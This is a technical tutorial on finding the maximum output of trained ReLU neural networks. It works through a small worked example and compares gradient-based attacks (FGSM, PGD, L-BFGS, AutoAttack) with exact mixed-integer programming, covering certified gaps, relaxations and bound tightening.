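# Exact and approximate global optimization of neural network outputs: runtime and optimality gaps

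## The problem: finding the largest output a network can produce

A trained neural network is a fixed function that maps input numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image, to output numbers, such as a steering angle. Global optimization of a network's output means finding the input, from a specified set, that produces the largest output.

People want to know a network's largest output for two reasons, though the mathematical problem is much the same for both. Sometimes they care about the network itself. For example, an engineer who lets a network steer a car has to know how badly it can steer. In other cases the network stands in for a process that is too laborious or too poorly understood to describe with equations, and they optimize the network to find good settings for the real process. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) divides the applications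 along this line. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) uses networks as stand-ins for three chemical processes.

### Networks and the output optimization query

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Write z₀ = x for the input. Each hidden layer k multiplies the values from the layer before by a matrix of weights Wₖ, adds a vector of biases bₖ, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network (the name is short for rectified linear unit) that function is max(0, s), so that

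zₖ = ReLU(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

The last layer has no ReLU, and its values are the output f(x). Training sets the weights and biases, and after that only x varies. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, which is active when the input to its ReLU is at least zero and inactive otherwise.

If the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, the layers together compute Tx + t for a single matrix T and vector t, because an active ReLU passes its input through unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero. A linear region is a set of inputs that produce the same on/off states. The network is linear on each region, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at their edges.

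The other ingredient is the input region X, the set of inputs under consideration. It is usually a polytope, meaning a bounded set that a list of linear inequalities describes, and most often simply a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, state the problem for a linear function of the outputs:

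maximize cᵀf(x) subject to x ∈ X.

This is the output optimization query. The user picks the vector c, which weights each output. If c has a 1 for one output and zeros elsewhere, the result is the largest value of that output. If c has +1 for one class of an image classifier and −1 for another, the result is the largest amount by which the first class's score can exceed the second's. Huchette and colleagues show how to use this query to check robustness. For an image that belongs to class i, X contains every image within a small distance of it, and the objective is the score of a wrong class k minus the score of class i. If the maximum is positive, the image that attains it scores higher for k than for i. If the maximum is negative, no such image exists in X. The query requires a linear objective, so for nonlinear ones Strong and colleagues suggest adding layers to the network that approximate,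 for instance, the square of an output.

Their simplest use case is a network that steers a car from a camera image. The problem is to find how far the wheel could mistakenly turn if every pixel may be wrong by up to 5%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one way to read the 5% is that X is the box of images in which each pixel lies within 0.05 of its recorded value. The network's single output is the steering angle, so maximizing with c = 1 gives the furthest turn in one direction and c = −1 gives the furthest turn in the other. The worst steering error is the larger of these two turns' deviations from the angle for the recorded image.

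A maximum always exists because f is continuous and X is closed and bounded. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) poses nearly the same problem, called range estimation, which is to find an interval that contains every output the network can produce over a given polyhedron of inputs.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has one input, one output and three hidden neurons:

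f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x−1) + 5·ReLU(x−2), with 0 ≤ x ≤ 3.

In the notation above, the hidden layer has weights 1, 1, 1 and biases 0, −1, −2, and the output layer has weights 2, −4, 5 and no bias. The input region is the interval from 0 to 3, and c = 1. The active ReLUs determine the formula for the output on each stretch of the interval.

| Input range | ReLU(x−1) | ReLU(x−2) | f(x) | Slope |
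|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | inactive | inactive | 2x | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | active | inactive | 4 − 2x | −2 |
| 2 to 3 | active | active | 3x − 6 | 3 |

So the function rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 2, falls to f(2) = 0 and rises again to f(3) = 3. The point x = 1 is a local maximum because every nearby input gives less than 2. The global maximum is 3, at x = 3.

Gradient-based optimizers repeatedly move the input in the direction that raises the output. If such a method starts anywhere below x = 2 (two thirds of the interval) and moves in small steps, it ends at x = 1 and misses the better peak. The slope also gives no sign that a peak is near. A smooth hill levels off near the top, but here the slope is 2 all the way up to x = 1 and then jumps to −2. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe more generally that a ReLU network's gradient is constant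 inside a linear region, so its size is a poor guide to whether a local optimum is near.

Since x is never negative on the interval, the neuron ReLU(x) is always active and can be replaced by x. The other two neurons are unstable, meaning that each can be on or off depending on the input, because x−1 ranges from −1 to 2 and x−2 ranges from −2 to 1. An exact solver has to determine which of their states matter. Two unstable neurons have four conceivable on/off combinations, but only three occur here because x cannot be both below 1 and above 2.

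A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ patterns of on and off, and so at most 2ᴺ linear regions. For the example, that limit is 8. Plate and colleagues also list sharper bounds that take the number of inputs into account. For one input and one layer of three neurons, the sharper bound is 4, which is the exact number of regions on the whole number line (the fourth region, x below 0, lies outside the interval). Huchette and colleagues describe a deliberately constructed one-input network with four neurons per layer, whose output is a zigzag of 4 pieces after one layer and 4ᴸ after L layers. With ten layers, or forty neurons, it already has more than a million pieces. Trained networks typically have far fewer regions than the theoretical limits allow, as Plate and colleagues note, but usually still far too many to go through one at a time.

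### The minimum perturbation query

The counterpart to the output optimization query is the minimum perturbation query. Given a starting input x₀ and a set of bad outputs, the goal is to find the smallest change to x₀ that produces one of those outputs. Strong and colleagues measure the change by the largest amount any single input moves (the L∞ norm). Their example is the smallest alteration to an image of a person that makes a network classify it as a stop sign.

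The small network outputs 0 at x₀ = 2, and we count any output of 1.5 or more as bad. The output reaches 1.5 at x = 1.25, a change of 0.75 to the left, and at x = 2.5, a change of 0.5 to the right. The smallest change that produces a bad output is therefore 0.5. Searching only to the left would give 0.75, which is enough to break the network but overestimates the smallest change needed.

One could answer the minimum perturbation query with a series of output optimization queries, by widening an interval around x₀ = 2 step by step and noting when the maximum first reaches 1.5, which happens at a half-width of 0.5. An output optimization query over a nonempty region always has an answer, but a minimum perturbation query may have none. For example, no input between 0 and 3 gives an output of 4. The bounds also differ, since a bad input gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, whereas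 any input found for the output optimization query gives a lower bound on the maximum.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the gap between them

Running the network on any allowed input gives a lower bound on the maximum. The largest output found so far is called the incumbent. In the example, trying x = 0 and x = 1 gives an incumbent of 2, so the true maximum is at least 2.

An upper bound, by contrast, is a claim that no input in the region gives an output above some number. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing more of them cannot by itself prove the bound. Checking the extremes of the region is not enough either. If the interval in the example ran only from 0 to 2, the output would be 0 at both endpoints, but the maximum, 2, would be in the middle.

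Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, found this problem in small steering networks in a driving simulator. At each camera position along a road, they took one clear image and one image in bad conditions, and blended the first into the second by raising a number s from 0 to 1. They then computed the average steering deviation along the road as a fraction of what the lane could absorb, so any value above 1 was out of tolerance. For a network trained only in clear conditions, the deviation was 0.69 in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun. Both are within tolerance, but the worst values were at intermediate strengths: 1.01 for fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 for low sun (s = 0.60). The fog value is barely over the limit, but the low-sun value clearly shows that the maximum can lie between the tested points. The team never drove the car at the intermediate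 strengths, so this is evidence about the network's output more than about crashes. The car left its lane on every lap under both full-strength conditions, which the full-strength deviations alone would not have predicted.

A crude proof that covers all inputs takes one line for the small network. Between 0 and 3, the term 2·ReLU(x) is at most 6, −4·ReLU(x−1) is at most 0, and 5·ReLU(x−2) is at most 5, so f(x) is at most 11. This bound is valid but loose because the three terms do not peak at the same x. At x = 3, where the first and last terms are largest, the middle term is −8. A better proof uses the linear regions. A linear function on an interval is largest at one of its ends, so the maximum of f is the largest of its values at the ends of the three regions, which are 0, 2, 0 and 3. This lowers the upper bound to 3. Checking every region is easy here, but it does not carry over to large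 networks.

A crude upper bound may be too high but is never too low, so it is safe but not always useful. Strong and colleagues give the example of learning only that a car's most extreme steering angle lies between −40 and 80 degrees.

There are two gaps to distinguish. The optimality gap is the true maximum minus the incumbent. It measures how much a search has missed, but computing it requires knowing the true maximum. The certified gap is the upper bound minus the incumbent, both of which are known. Since the upper bound is never below the true maximum, the certified gap is never smaller than the optimality gap. Here are both gaps for the example, with the crude upper bound of 11.

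| Best input so far | Incumbent | Optimality gap | Certified gap | Certified gap ÷ incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 | infinite |
| x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 450% |
| x = 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 267% |

In the bottom row, the search has already found the best input, but the certified gap is still 8. This happens in practice too. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, a help page for a widely used commercial solver, describes runs in which the solver finds the global optimum early and spends the remaining time lowering the upper bound until it proves that no better solution exists.

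The last column is a relative gap, so its value depends on the denominator. The optimality gap of 1 in the middle row is a third of the true maximum, so it could be reported as 33%. For the certified gap, Gurobi divides by the absolute value of the incumbent and sets the result to infinity when the incumbent is zero and the bound is not, according to its *MIPGap* manual page. According to a reply in the support-forum thread *Weird result in GAP with negative best objective values and positive best bound values*, the modelling system GAMS divides by the larger of the incumbent and the bound in absolute value, and the solver SCIP divides by the smaller. With an incumbent of 2 and a bound of 11, GAMS would report 82%, while Gurobi and SCIP would report 450%. A percentage gap means little without its denominator, and the absolute gap is safer for outputs near zero.

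An exact solver is one that, given enough time, reduces the certified gap to a stated tolerance, which need not be zero. Gurobi by default stops at a relative gap of 0.0001, so with an incumbent of 3 it would stop once the upper bound fell below 3.0003, a difference that hardly matters for steering angles. A separate absolute tolerance, 10⁻¹⁰ by default according to Gurobi's *MIPGapAbs* page, can also end the run.

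A verifier does the narrower job of checking whether a given property of the output holds for every input in a region. It should return no for f(x) ≤ 2.5 on the whole interval, and can give x = 3 as a counterexample. For f(x) ≤ 5, it should return yes. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes soundness from completeness. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only when it does. A complete one never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. Many fast verifiers are sound but not complete. For example, one that relied on the crude bound of 11 could not confirm that f(x) ≤ 5, although it is true. Even a correct yes or no shows only whether the maximum exceeds the number being tested.

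The choice between the families of methods is a tradeoff between runtime and optimality gap. Strong and colleagues ran three gradient-based optimizers, FGSM, PGD and L-BFGS, on output optimization queries, and the median times were all below 0.4 seconds. Each run produced an incumbent but no upper bound. They also ran three exact solvers on a larger set of 785 queries of both types, with a limit of two hours per query. All three solvers failed on 263 of these queries, even though the largest network had only 800 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards.

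## Gradient-based optimizers: FGSM, PGD and L-BFGS

Gradient-based optimizers differ in how they use the slope of the output to choose the next input. The objective of the output optimization query is g(x) = cᵀf(x), and its gradient ∇g(x) lists the slope with respect to each coordinate of x. Most of the literature on these methods concerns adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a classifier gets wrong, so researchers often call the optimizers attacks. An attack's objective is usually a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. For a given classifier, lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

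### The update rules

FGSM, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes a single step. On a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give a rule that reads, with g in place of their loss,

x = x₀ + ε·sign(∇g(x₀)).

FGSM moves each input to its upper limit if its slope at x₀ is positive and to its lower limit if its slope is negative. If no slope is zero, the result is the corner of the box where a linear function with those slopes is largest. FGSM is therefore exact when one linear region covers the whole box. Otherwise, it uses the slopes at x₀ for the whole box even though they can differ elsewhere.

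PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time (here it ascends, but the name has stuck):

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α·sign(∇g(xₖ))).

The step size is α, and P maps a point to the nearest point in the input region X. Some versions use the gradient itself instead of its sign. If X is a box, P resets each coordinate that is outside its limits to the nearest limit. If X is a general polytope, each projection requires solving a convex quadratic program, as Tong and colleagues note.

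L-BFGS is the limited-memory version of a method named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. It minimizes, so to maximize g one runs it on h = −g. At each point xₖ it builds a quadratic model of the objective:

h(xₖ) + ∇h(xₖ)ᵀ(x − xₖ) + ½(x − xₖ)ᵀBₖ(x − xₖ).

The matrix Bₖ estimates curvature, which is how the gradient changes from place to place. L-BFGS builds Bₖ without computing second derivatives. It stores the change in the input (s) and the change in the gradient (y) for each recent step, and it builds Bₖ from these pairs so that Bₖs = y for the latest pair. *A Limited-Memory Quasi-Newton Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Nonsmooth Optimization* (Keskar and Wächter, 2016) puts the usual number of stored pairs at 5 to 20.

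*A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization* (Byrd, Lu and Nocedal) introduced L-BFGS-B, the version of L-BFGS for box constraints. Each iteration first finds the first local minimum of the quadratic model along the steepest-descent path, projected onto the box. It then fixes the inputs that have reached a bound and minimizes the model over the others. Finally, a line search tries points between the current point xₖ and the result until one improves the true objective by enough.

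### What curvature means on a piecewise linear function

A ReLU network has zero curvature inside each linear region and undefined curvature at the kinks between regions. If a step s stays inside one region, the gradient does not change, so the gradient difference y is 0 and the pair (s, y) provides no useful curvature information. L-BFGS-B discards this pair, along with any other for which sᵀy is not clearly positive.

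If a step crosses a peak of f, the gradient jumps, and the curvature estimate is the jump divided by the length of the step. In the small network from the previous section, h = −f has slope 2 just to the right of x = 1 and −2 just to the left. A step from 1.5 to 0.9 has s = −0.6 and y = −4, which gives an estimate of about 6.7. A step from 1.01 to 0.99 has the same y but s = −0.02, which gives 200. The estimate grows without limit as steps across the peak get shorter.

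Curvature estimates can help a great deal on a function with creases when it has several inputs. Lewis and Overton (2012), in *Nonsmooth optimization via quasi-Newton methods*, give the example of minimizing 6|x₁| + 3x₂, which a ReLU network with four hidden neurons can compute. The function decreases without bound as x₂ decreases. Steepest descent from (2, 3), with a simple line search, moves to (−1, 1.5), then to (0.5, 0.75), and continues back and forth across the crease at x₁ = 0. Each step is half as long as the last, so it converges to the origin, which is not a local minimum. Full BFGS, which stores the whole matrix, quickly drives the value down with the same line search. The likely reason is that a huge curvature estimate across the crease shortens steps in that direction and lets the method move along the crease, though Lewis and Overton call their explanation far from complete.

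Asl and Overton (2020), in *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions*, found that L-BFGS often broke down at a poor solution on nonsmooth problems, in sharp contrast to full BFGS. Their problems were convex, so every local minimum was also global. Networks are harder to optimize because they also have multiple local maxima. Even so, L-BFGS came closest of the three methods to the true maxima in Strong and colleagues' tests.

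### The three methods on the small network

The interval from 0 to 3 is a box with centre 1.5 and half-width 1.5. At the centre the output is 1 and the slope is −2.

FGSM moves the full 1.5 to the left and returns x = 0, where the output is 0. This is worse than the output at the starting point, so it helps to keep the better of the two points. PGD with signed steps of 0.1 moves through 1.4 and 1.3 to x = 1, where the output is 2, and then stays near that point. L-BFGS also moves left and stays near the same peak because its line search accepts only improvements. The optimality gap is 3 for FGSM, 1 for PGD and at least 1 for L-BFGS.

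The basin of attraction of a peak is the set of starting points from which a method ends up at that peak. For small steps, the basin of the peak at x = 1 is all starting points below x = 2.

The result also depends on step size. With signed steps of 0.2, PGD moves to 1.3 and 1.1, then alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, so it never finds a value above 1.8. With steps of 2.5, it moves from 1.5 to 0, then to 2.5, and then to the global maximum at 3. Small steps climb the nearest peak accurately. Large steps can reach another basin, but whether that basin is better is largely luck.

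### The cost of a gradient

In a network with n₀ inputs and d hidden layers of m neurons each, computing one output takes about n₀m multiplications for the first hidden layer, m² for each of the other d − 1 layers, and a few more for the output layer. A second pass, in the opposite direction, computes the gradient. It starts from the output weights and multiplies them by one weight matrix after another, setting the entries of inactive neurons to zero. Each step multiplies a vector by a matrix, so each hidden layer again takes about m² multiplications. One gradient therefore takes O(dm² + n₀m) operations, where O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". Projection onto a box adds only O(n₀).

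The 800-ReLU network that Strong and colleagues tested has 784 inputs, 20 hidden layers of 40 neurons and 10 outputs. One forward pass takes about 62,000 multiplications (31,360 + 30,400 + 400), and a gradient takes roughly twice that. A thousand gradient steps need around 124 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in well under a second.

Running T steps from each of R starting points takes O(RT(dm² + n₀m)) time, so for fixed R and T the runtime is polynomial in the network's size. Doubling the width of the network above roughly triples the time per step, while the number of conceivable on/off patterns rises from 2⁸⁰⁰ to 2¹⁶⁰⁰. L-BFGS also processes its stored pairs at each step, which takes time proportional to n₀, and its line search may need extra gradients.

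Strong and colleagues expected the runtime of all three methods to scale polynomially but did not measure the scaling. Their median times were 0.13 seconds for FGSM, 0.19 for PGD and 0.35 for L-BFGS. The mean for L-BFGS was 68.7 seconds, which they attributed to a fault in their implementation that slowed several queries. Even if each run takes polynomial time, the number of runs needed to find a good answer can grow exponentially.

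### Restarts

The simplest remedy for a bad basin is to restart from other points and keep the best result. If PGD with small steps starts at a uniformly random point between 0 and 3, it reaches the global maximum only when the starting point is above x = 2, which happens with probability 1/3. Ten independent starts all miss it with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

More generally, if the best basin fills a share p of the region, then R random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴿ. But nobody knows p in advance. Ten runs would all return 2 about 2% of the time if p were 1/3, but about 90% of the time if p were 1/100.

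The share can also shrink very fast as inputs are added. Consider a network with 20 inputs that adds up 20 copies of the small network, one for each input. It has 60 hidden neurons and a maximum of 60. Each input climbs its own nearest peak, so a random start reaches the global maximum with probability (1/3)²⁰, about one in 3.5 billion. (Anyone who knew the structure could solve each input separately, but gradient search makes no use of that.)

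This network is a useful comparison for a 2017 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who tested classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of five examples. The final losses for each example were tightly clustered, with no outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with much larger values might exist.

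That reservation matters a great deal for global optimization, because PGD would produce similar results on the 20-input network. Its runs end at widely separated points, with values that average 46.7 and have a standard deviation of 2.1. The best of 100,000 runs would most likely be 56, and nothing in the results would indicate that the true maximum is 60, more than six standard deviations above the mean. The network is contrived, and trained networks may well be easier to optimize. But clustered results show only what PGD tends to find from random starts, and they don't give an upper bound on the output.

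Exact answers on small networks confirm that this problem occurs. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier to find the smallest adversarial perturbations for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. In the worst cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the best answer and then settled in an inferior local minimum. Taking random steps first did not help significantly. Starting with a small step towards the best answer did help, but this requires knowing the answer in advance.

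Restarts can still reduce accuracy far more than extra steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that moving to 100 PGD steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 test images, so sampling error alone could account for a point or two. The drop is consistent with the clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw, since a slightly higher loss is enough to change the classifier's answer on an image it only just gets right.

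### Flat and hidden gradients

All three methods stop when the gradient is zero, which on a ReLU network can happen far from any maximum. For example, the single neuron ReLU(x − 2) on the interval from 0 to 3 has a maximum of 1 at x = 3, but its slope is zero everywhere below 2. All three methods stay at x = 1.5 if they start there, and return a value of 0.

Tong and colleagues point out that adding layers can also make the gradient shrink towards zero or blow up, because the gradient is a product of many weight matrices. A signed step helps because it ignores the gradient's size, but it stops helping once the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero.

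The choice of objective can also make the gradient nearly vanish. Classifier attacks often maximize the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is almost zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model on which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD barely worked. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made the attack far more effective, even though it changes none of the model's decisions. An output optimization query avoids this problem because it maximizes the raw scores directly.

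Gradient masking occurs when the network, or a step placed in front of it, hides a slope that would otherwise be useful. Suppose the small network first rounds x to the nearest 0.1. The maximum is still 3 and no output changes by more than 0.15, but the slope is now zero wherever it exists. Gradient search therefore fails completely, although the function is no safer than before. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Athalye and colleagues with showing that gradient masking can make defences against adversarial examples look stronger than they are. One workaround is to replace the hidden slope with a surrogate, for instance by treating the rounding step as if it had slope 1.

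*Keep It Real* (2025) applied such surrogates to defences that compress an image before classifying it. One compression model, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradient but failed against surrogate gradients and attacks that used no gradient through the defence. Another, CRDR, withstood all of these attacks, which suggests that its robustness was not just gradient masking.

An attack can be tested without an exact solver by making the input region so large that the answer is obvious. If every pixel may take any value, the region contains images of every class, so a working attack should always succeed. Failure therefore shows that the optimizer is at fault, although success proves little. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers that read paper ballots, ran this test on a ResNet-20 network. PGD and two variants of it, all using cross-entropy, failed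 to reduce robust accuracy to zero, and in one case a variant with momentum left it at 16%.

### Adaptive steps and pools of attacks

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the box, and adds momentum by combining 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the budget, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not cut at that checkpoint. After a cut, it resumes from the best point so far.

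On the small network, Auto-PGD starts at 1.5 and moves to 0, 1.875, about 0.94, 2.25 and 3. It reaches the global maximum in five steps because its large early steps happen to carry it over the valley at x = 2.

Across 43 classifiers, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best fixed setting of PGD. It beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of the classifiers. On most of the other 11, the defence masked its gradients, and PGD with the largest fixed step worked best. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler method, drawing the step size at random. This beat ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without the extra computation of restarts. Tong and colleagues' Perturbed Projected Gradient Ascent instead restarts from a random point near the best one found so far.

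Since methods fail for different reasons, it also makes sense to run several. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD on a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it

An input counts as robust only if the classifier withstands all four attacks on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two. For 13 of them, the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Most of those papers had relied on PGD or something weaker, which is strong evidence that a single gradient method, run with whatever settings its user picks, often falls well short of the best reachable result. The same idea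 applies to output optimization, where one would run several methods and keep the highest output, since adding a method can never lower it.

AutoAttack is still in regular use. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes it as a standard, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 validation examples for each model. Because AutoAttack is slow, *Auto-ART* (2026) first runs a quick screen for gradient masking, and reports that this makes the whole evaluation five to six times faster. One of its fast-to-compute scores ranked models much as full AutoAttack did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82 (1 means an identical order), so the two order some pairs of models differently.

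Plain PGD with a few restarts is also still common. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two image network designs and repeated its PGD attacks with three random starts per input. The attacks succeeded more often, but the same design was still more vulnerable under small perturbations.

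## Exact solving by mixed-integer programming

Gradient-based optimizers return an incumbent but no upper bound. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver returns both and narrows the gap between them until it closes or time runs out. A mixed-integer program has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Without the whole-number requirement, it would be a linear program (LP), which solvers can usually solve quickly even with thousands of variables. A ReLU network fits this format because its only nonlinearity is whether each neuron is on or off, which a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent.

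### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

For a single neuron, write s for the value that enters the ReLU and y = max(0, s) for the value that leaves it. Suppose s stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every input in the region. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and y = s. If u is at most 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and it needs a binary variable a and four inequalities:

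- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ s
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ s. Together with y ≥ s, this gives y = s, and y ≥ 0 then allows only inputs with s ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ s allows only inputs with s ≤ 0. In each case the remaining inequality has no effect because s always lies between l and u. This is called the big-M encoding, after the large constant M that often replaces −l and u.

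The full program for an output optimization query sets z₀ = x and adds, for each hidden layer k, the equation sₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ and the four inequalities for each unstable neuron. The objective is cᵀf(x), which is linear in the values of the last hidden layer. Every allowed input gives a solution with the same objective value, and every solution comes from an allowed input, so the program and the query have the same maximum.

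In the small network, ReLU(x) is always active and only the other two neurons need binary variables. Writing y₂ and y₃ for their outputs, the program is to maximize 2x − 4y₂ + 5y₃ subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 and

- y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x − 1, y₂ ≤ 2a₂, y₂ ≤ (x − 1) + (1 − a₂)
- y₃ ≥ 0, y₃ ≥ x − 2, y₃ ≤ a₃, y₃ ≤ (x − 2) + 2(1 − a₃)

with a₂ and a₃ each equal to 0 or 1.

### The triangle relaxation

If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the program becomes an LP. This is a relaxation, so its maximum is an upper bound on the network's output. Eliminating a from the last two inequalities leaves

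y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides. The triangle rises highest above it at s = 0, by −lu/(u − l), so wider bounds allow larger errors.

For the last neuron of the small network, l = −2 and u = 1, and the line is y₃ ≤ x/3. The objective contains +5y₃, so the LP sets y₃ to its upper bound, x/3. It also contains −4y₂, so the LP sets y₂ to its lower bound, max(0, x − 1), which is the correct value. The LP therefore maximizes 2x − 4·max(0, x − 1) + 5x/3. Its maximum is 11/3 (about 3.67), at x = 1, while the true maximum is 3.

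If we replace both bounds of the last neuron with M = 10 and put no separate upper limit on its output, the line becomes y₃ ≤ (x + 8)/2, and the LP's maximum is 25.5, at x = 3. There the relaxation lets the neuron output 5.5, although its true output is 1. The upper bound of 25.5 is valid but even looser than the crude bound of 11.

Less extreme choices also loosen the LP bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports that three earlier MIP verifiers used the larger of −l and u for both bounds. This gives M = 2 for the last neuron and an LP maximum of 5.5.

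### Closing the gap by branch and bound

The first relaxation, before any branching, is called the root. For the small network with tight bounds, the root solution has x = 1 and a₃ = 1/3, which is not a possible state of the neuron. But x = 1 is an allowed input, and running the network on it gives an output of 2. The solver then has an incumbent of 2 and an upper bound of 3.67, so the certified gap is 1.67.

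The solver then splits the problem on a₃. With a₃ = 0, the inequalities force y₃ = 0 and x ≤ 2, and the LP's maximum is 2. This case cannot beat the incumbent, so the solver discards it. With a₃ = 1, the inequalities force y₃ = x − 2 and x ≥ 2, and the LP's maximum is 3, at x = 3. The network also outputs 3 at that point, so the incumbent and the upper bound are now equal. The solver finishes after three LPs, without splitting on a₂.

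On a larger network, the solver keeps splitting the open cases. The overall upper bound is the largest bound among them (or the incumbent, if that is larger). As the search continues, this bound can only fall and the incumbent can only rise. A user who stops the search on the small network after the root node knows that the maximum is between 2 and 3.67.

With M = 10, the small network still needs only three LPs because fixing a₃ removes the error. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, however, each split removes only a small part of the error. Weak relaxations then leave many cases with bounds above the incumbent, and the solver has to split them again. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each unstable neuron. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the complexity of MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on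 this encoding, as exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs.

Very large values of M can also make an "exact" answer wrong. Solvers compute with rounded numbers, so they accept binary variables that are within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁵ and M is a million, a solver could treat a = 10⁻⁵ as 0 and still let an inactive neuron output 10.

### Tightening the bounds

The solver needs l and u for every neuron before it starts, and there are three main ways to compute them. To compare these methods, suppose a second layer contained a neuron whose input is the small network's output f(x).

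| Method | Work per neuron | Bounds on f(x) | Greatest height of the triangle above the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | one weighted sum for each bound | −8 to 11 | 4.6 |
| LP-based | two LPs | −1.33 to 3.67 | 1.0 |
| MIP-based | two MIPs | 0 to 3 | none (stable) |

Interval arithmetic adds up the extreme values of the incoming terms, as in the crude bound of 11. The LP-based method minimizes and maximizes the neuron's input over the relaxation of the earlier layers, so it accounts for some of the dependence between terms. The MIP-based method solves the same two problems with binary variables instead of relaxed ones. It gives the exact range, which shows here that the extra neuron is always active and needs no binary variable. But each MIP is an output optimization query on the earlier part of the network and can itself be hard to solve.

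MIPVerify combines the two faster methods by computing interval bounds first, then solving LPs only for neurons that those bounds leave unstable. In the first layer, interval arithmetic is exact on a box because the inputs vary independently, so LPs would not tighten the bounds. Liu and colleagues describe MIPVerify as an extension of an earlier verifier, NSVerify, which required the user to specify M.

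Tjeng and colleagues tested these choices on a digit classifier in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1. A query took 3.5 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent computing bounds, and the search explored about two cases. Skipping the interval step and computing bounds only with LPs raised the average to 7.8 seconds. They also tried computing one set of bounds that held for every possible image and reusing it for each query. Computing this set took about an hour, and because its bounds were looser, the average search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds and the average number of cases from 2 to 650. The classifier had been trained to be provably robust, which makes it an easy case, but the comparison shows how much computing bounds for the queried region can shorten the search.

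Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, studied whether MIP-based bounds are worth the time they take to compute. They trained 96 digit classifiers and allowed up to an hour for each bound. If a MIP runs out of time, its current upper bound is still valid. The LP-based bounds were much faster to compute and usually close to the MIP-based ones. The difference grew exponentially from layer to layer, but even in the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the LP-based bound was only twice as large.

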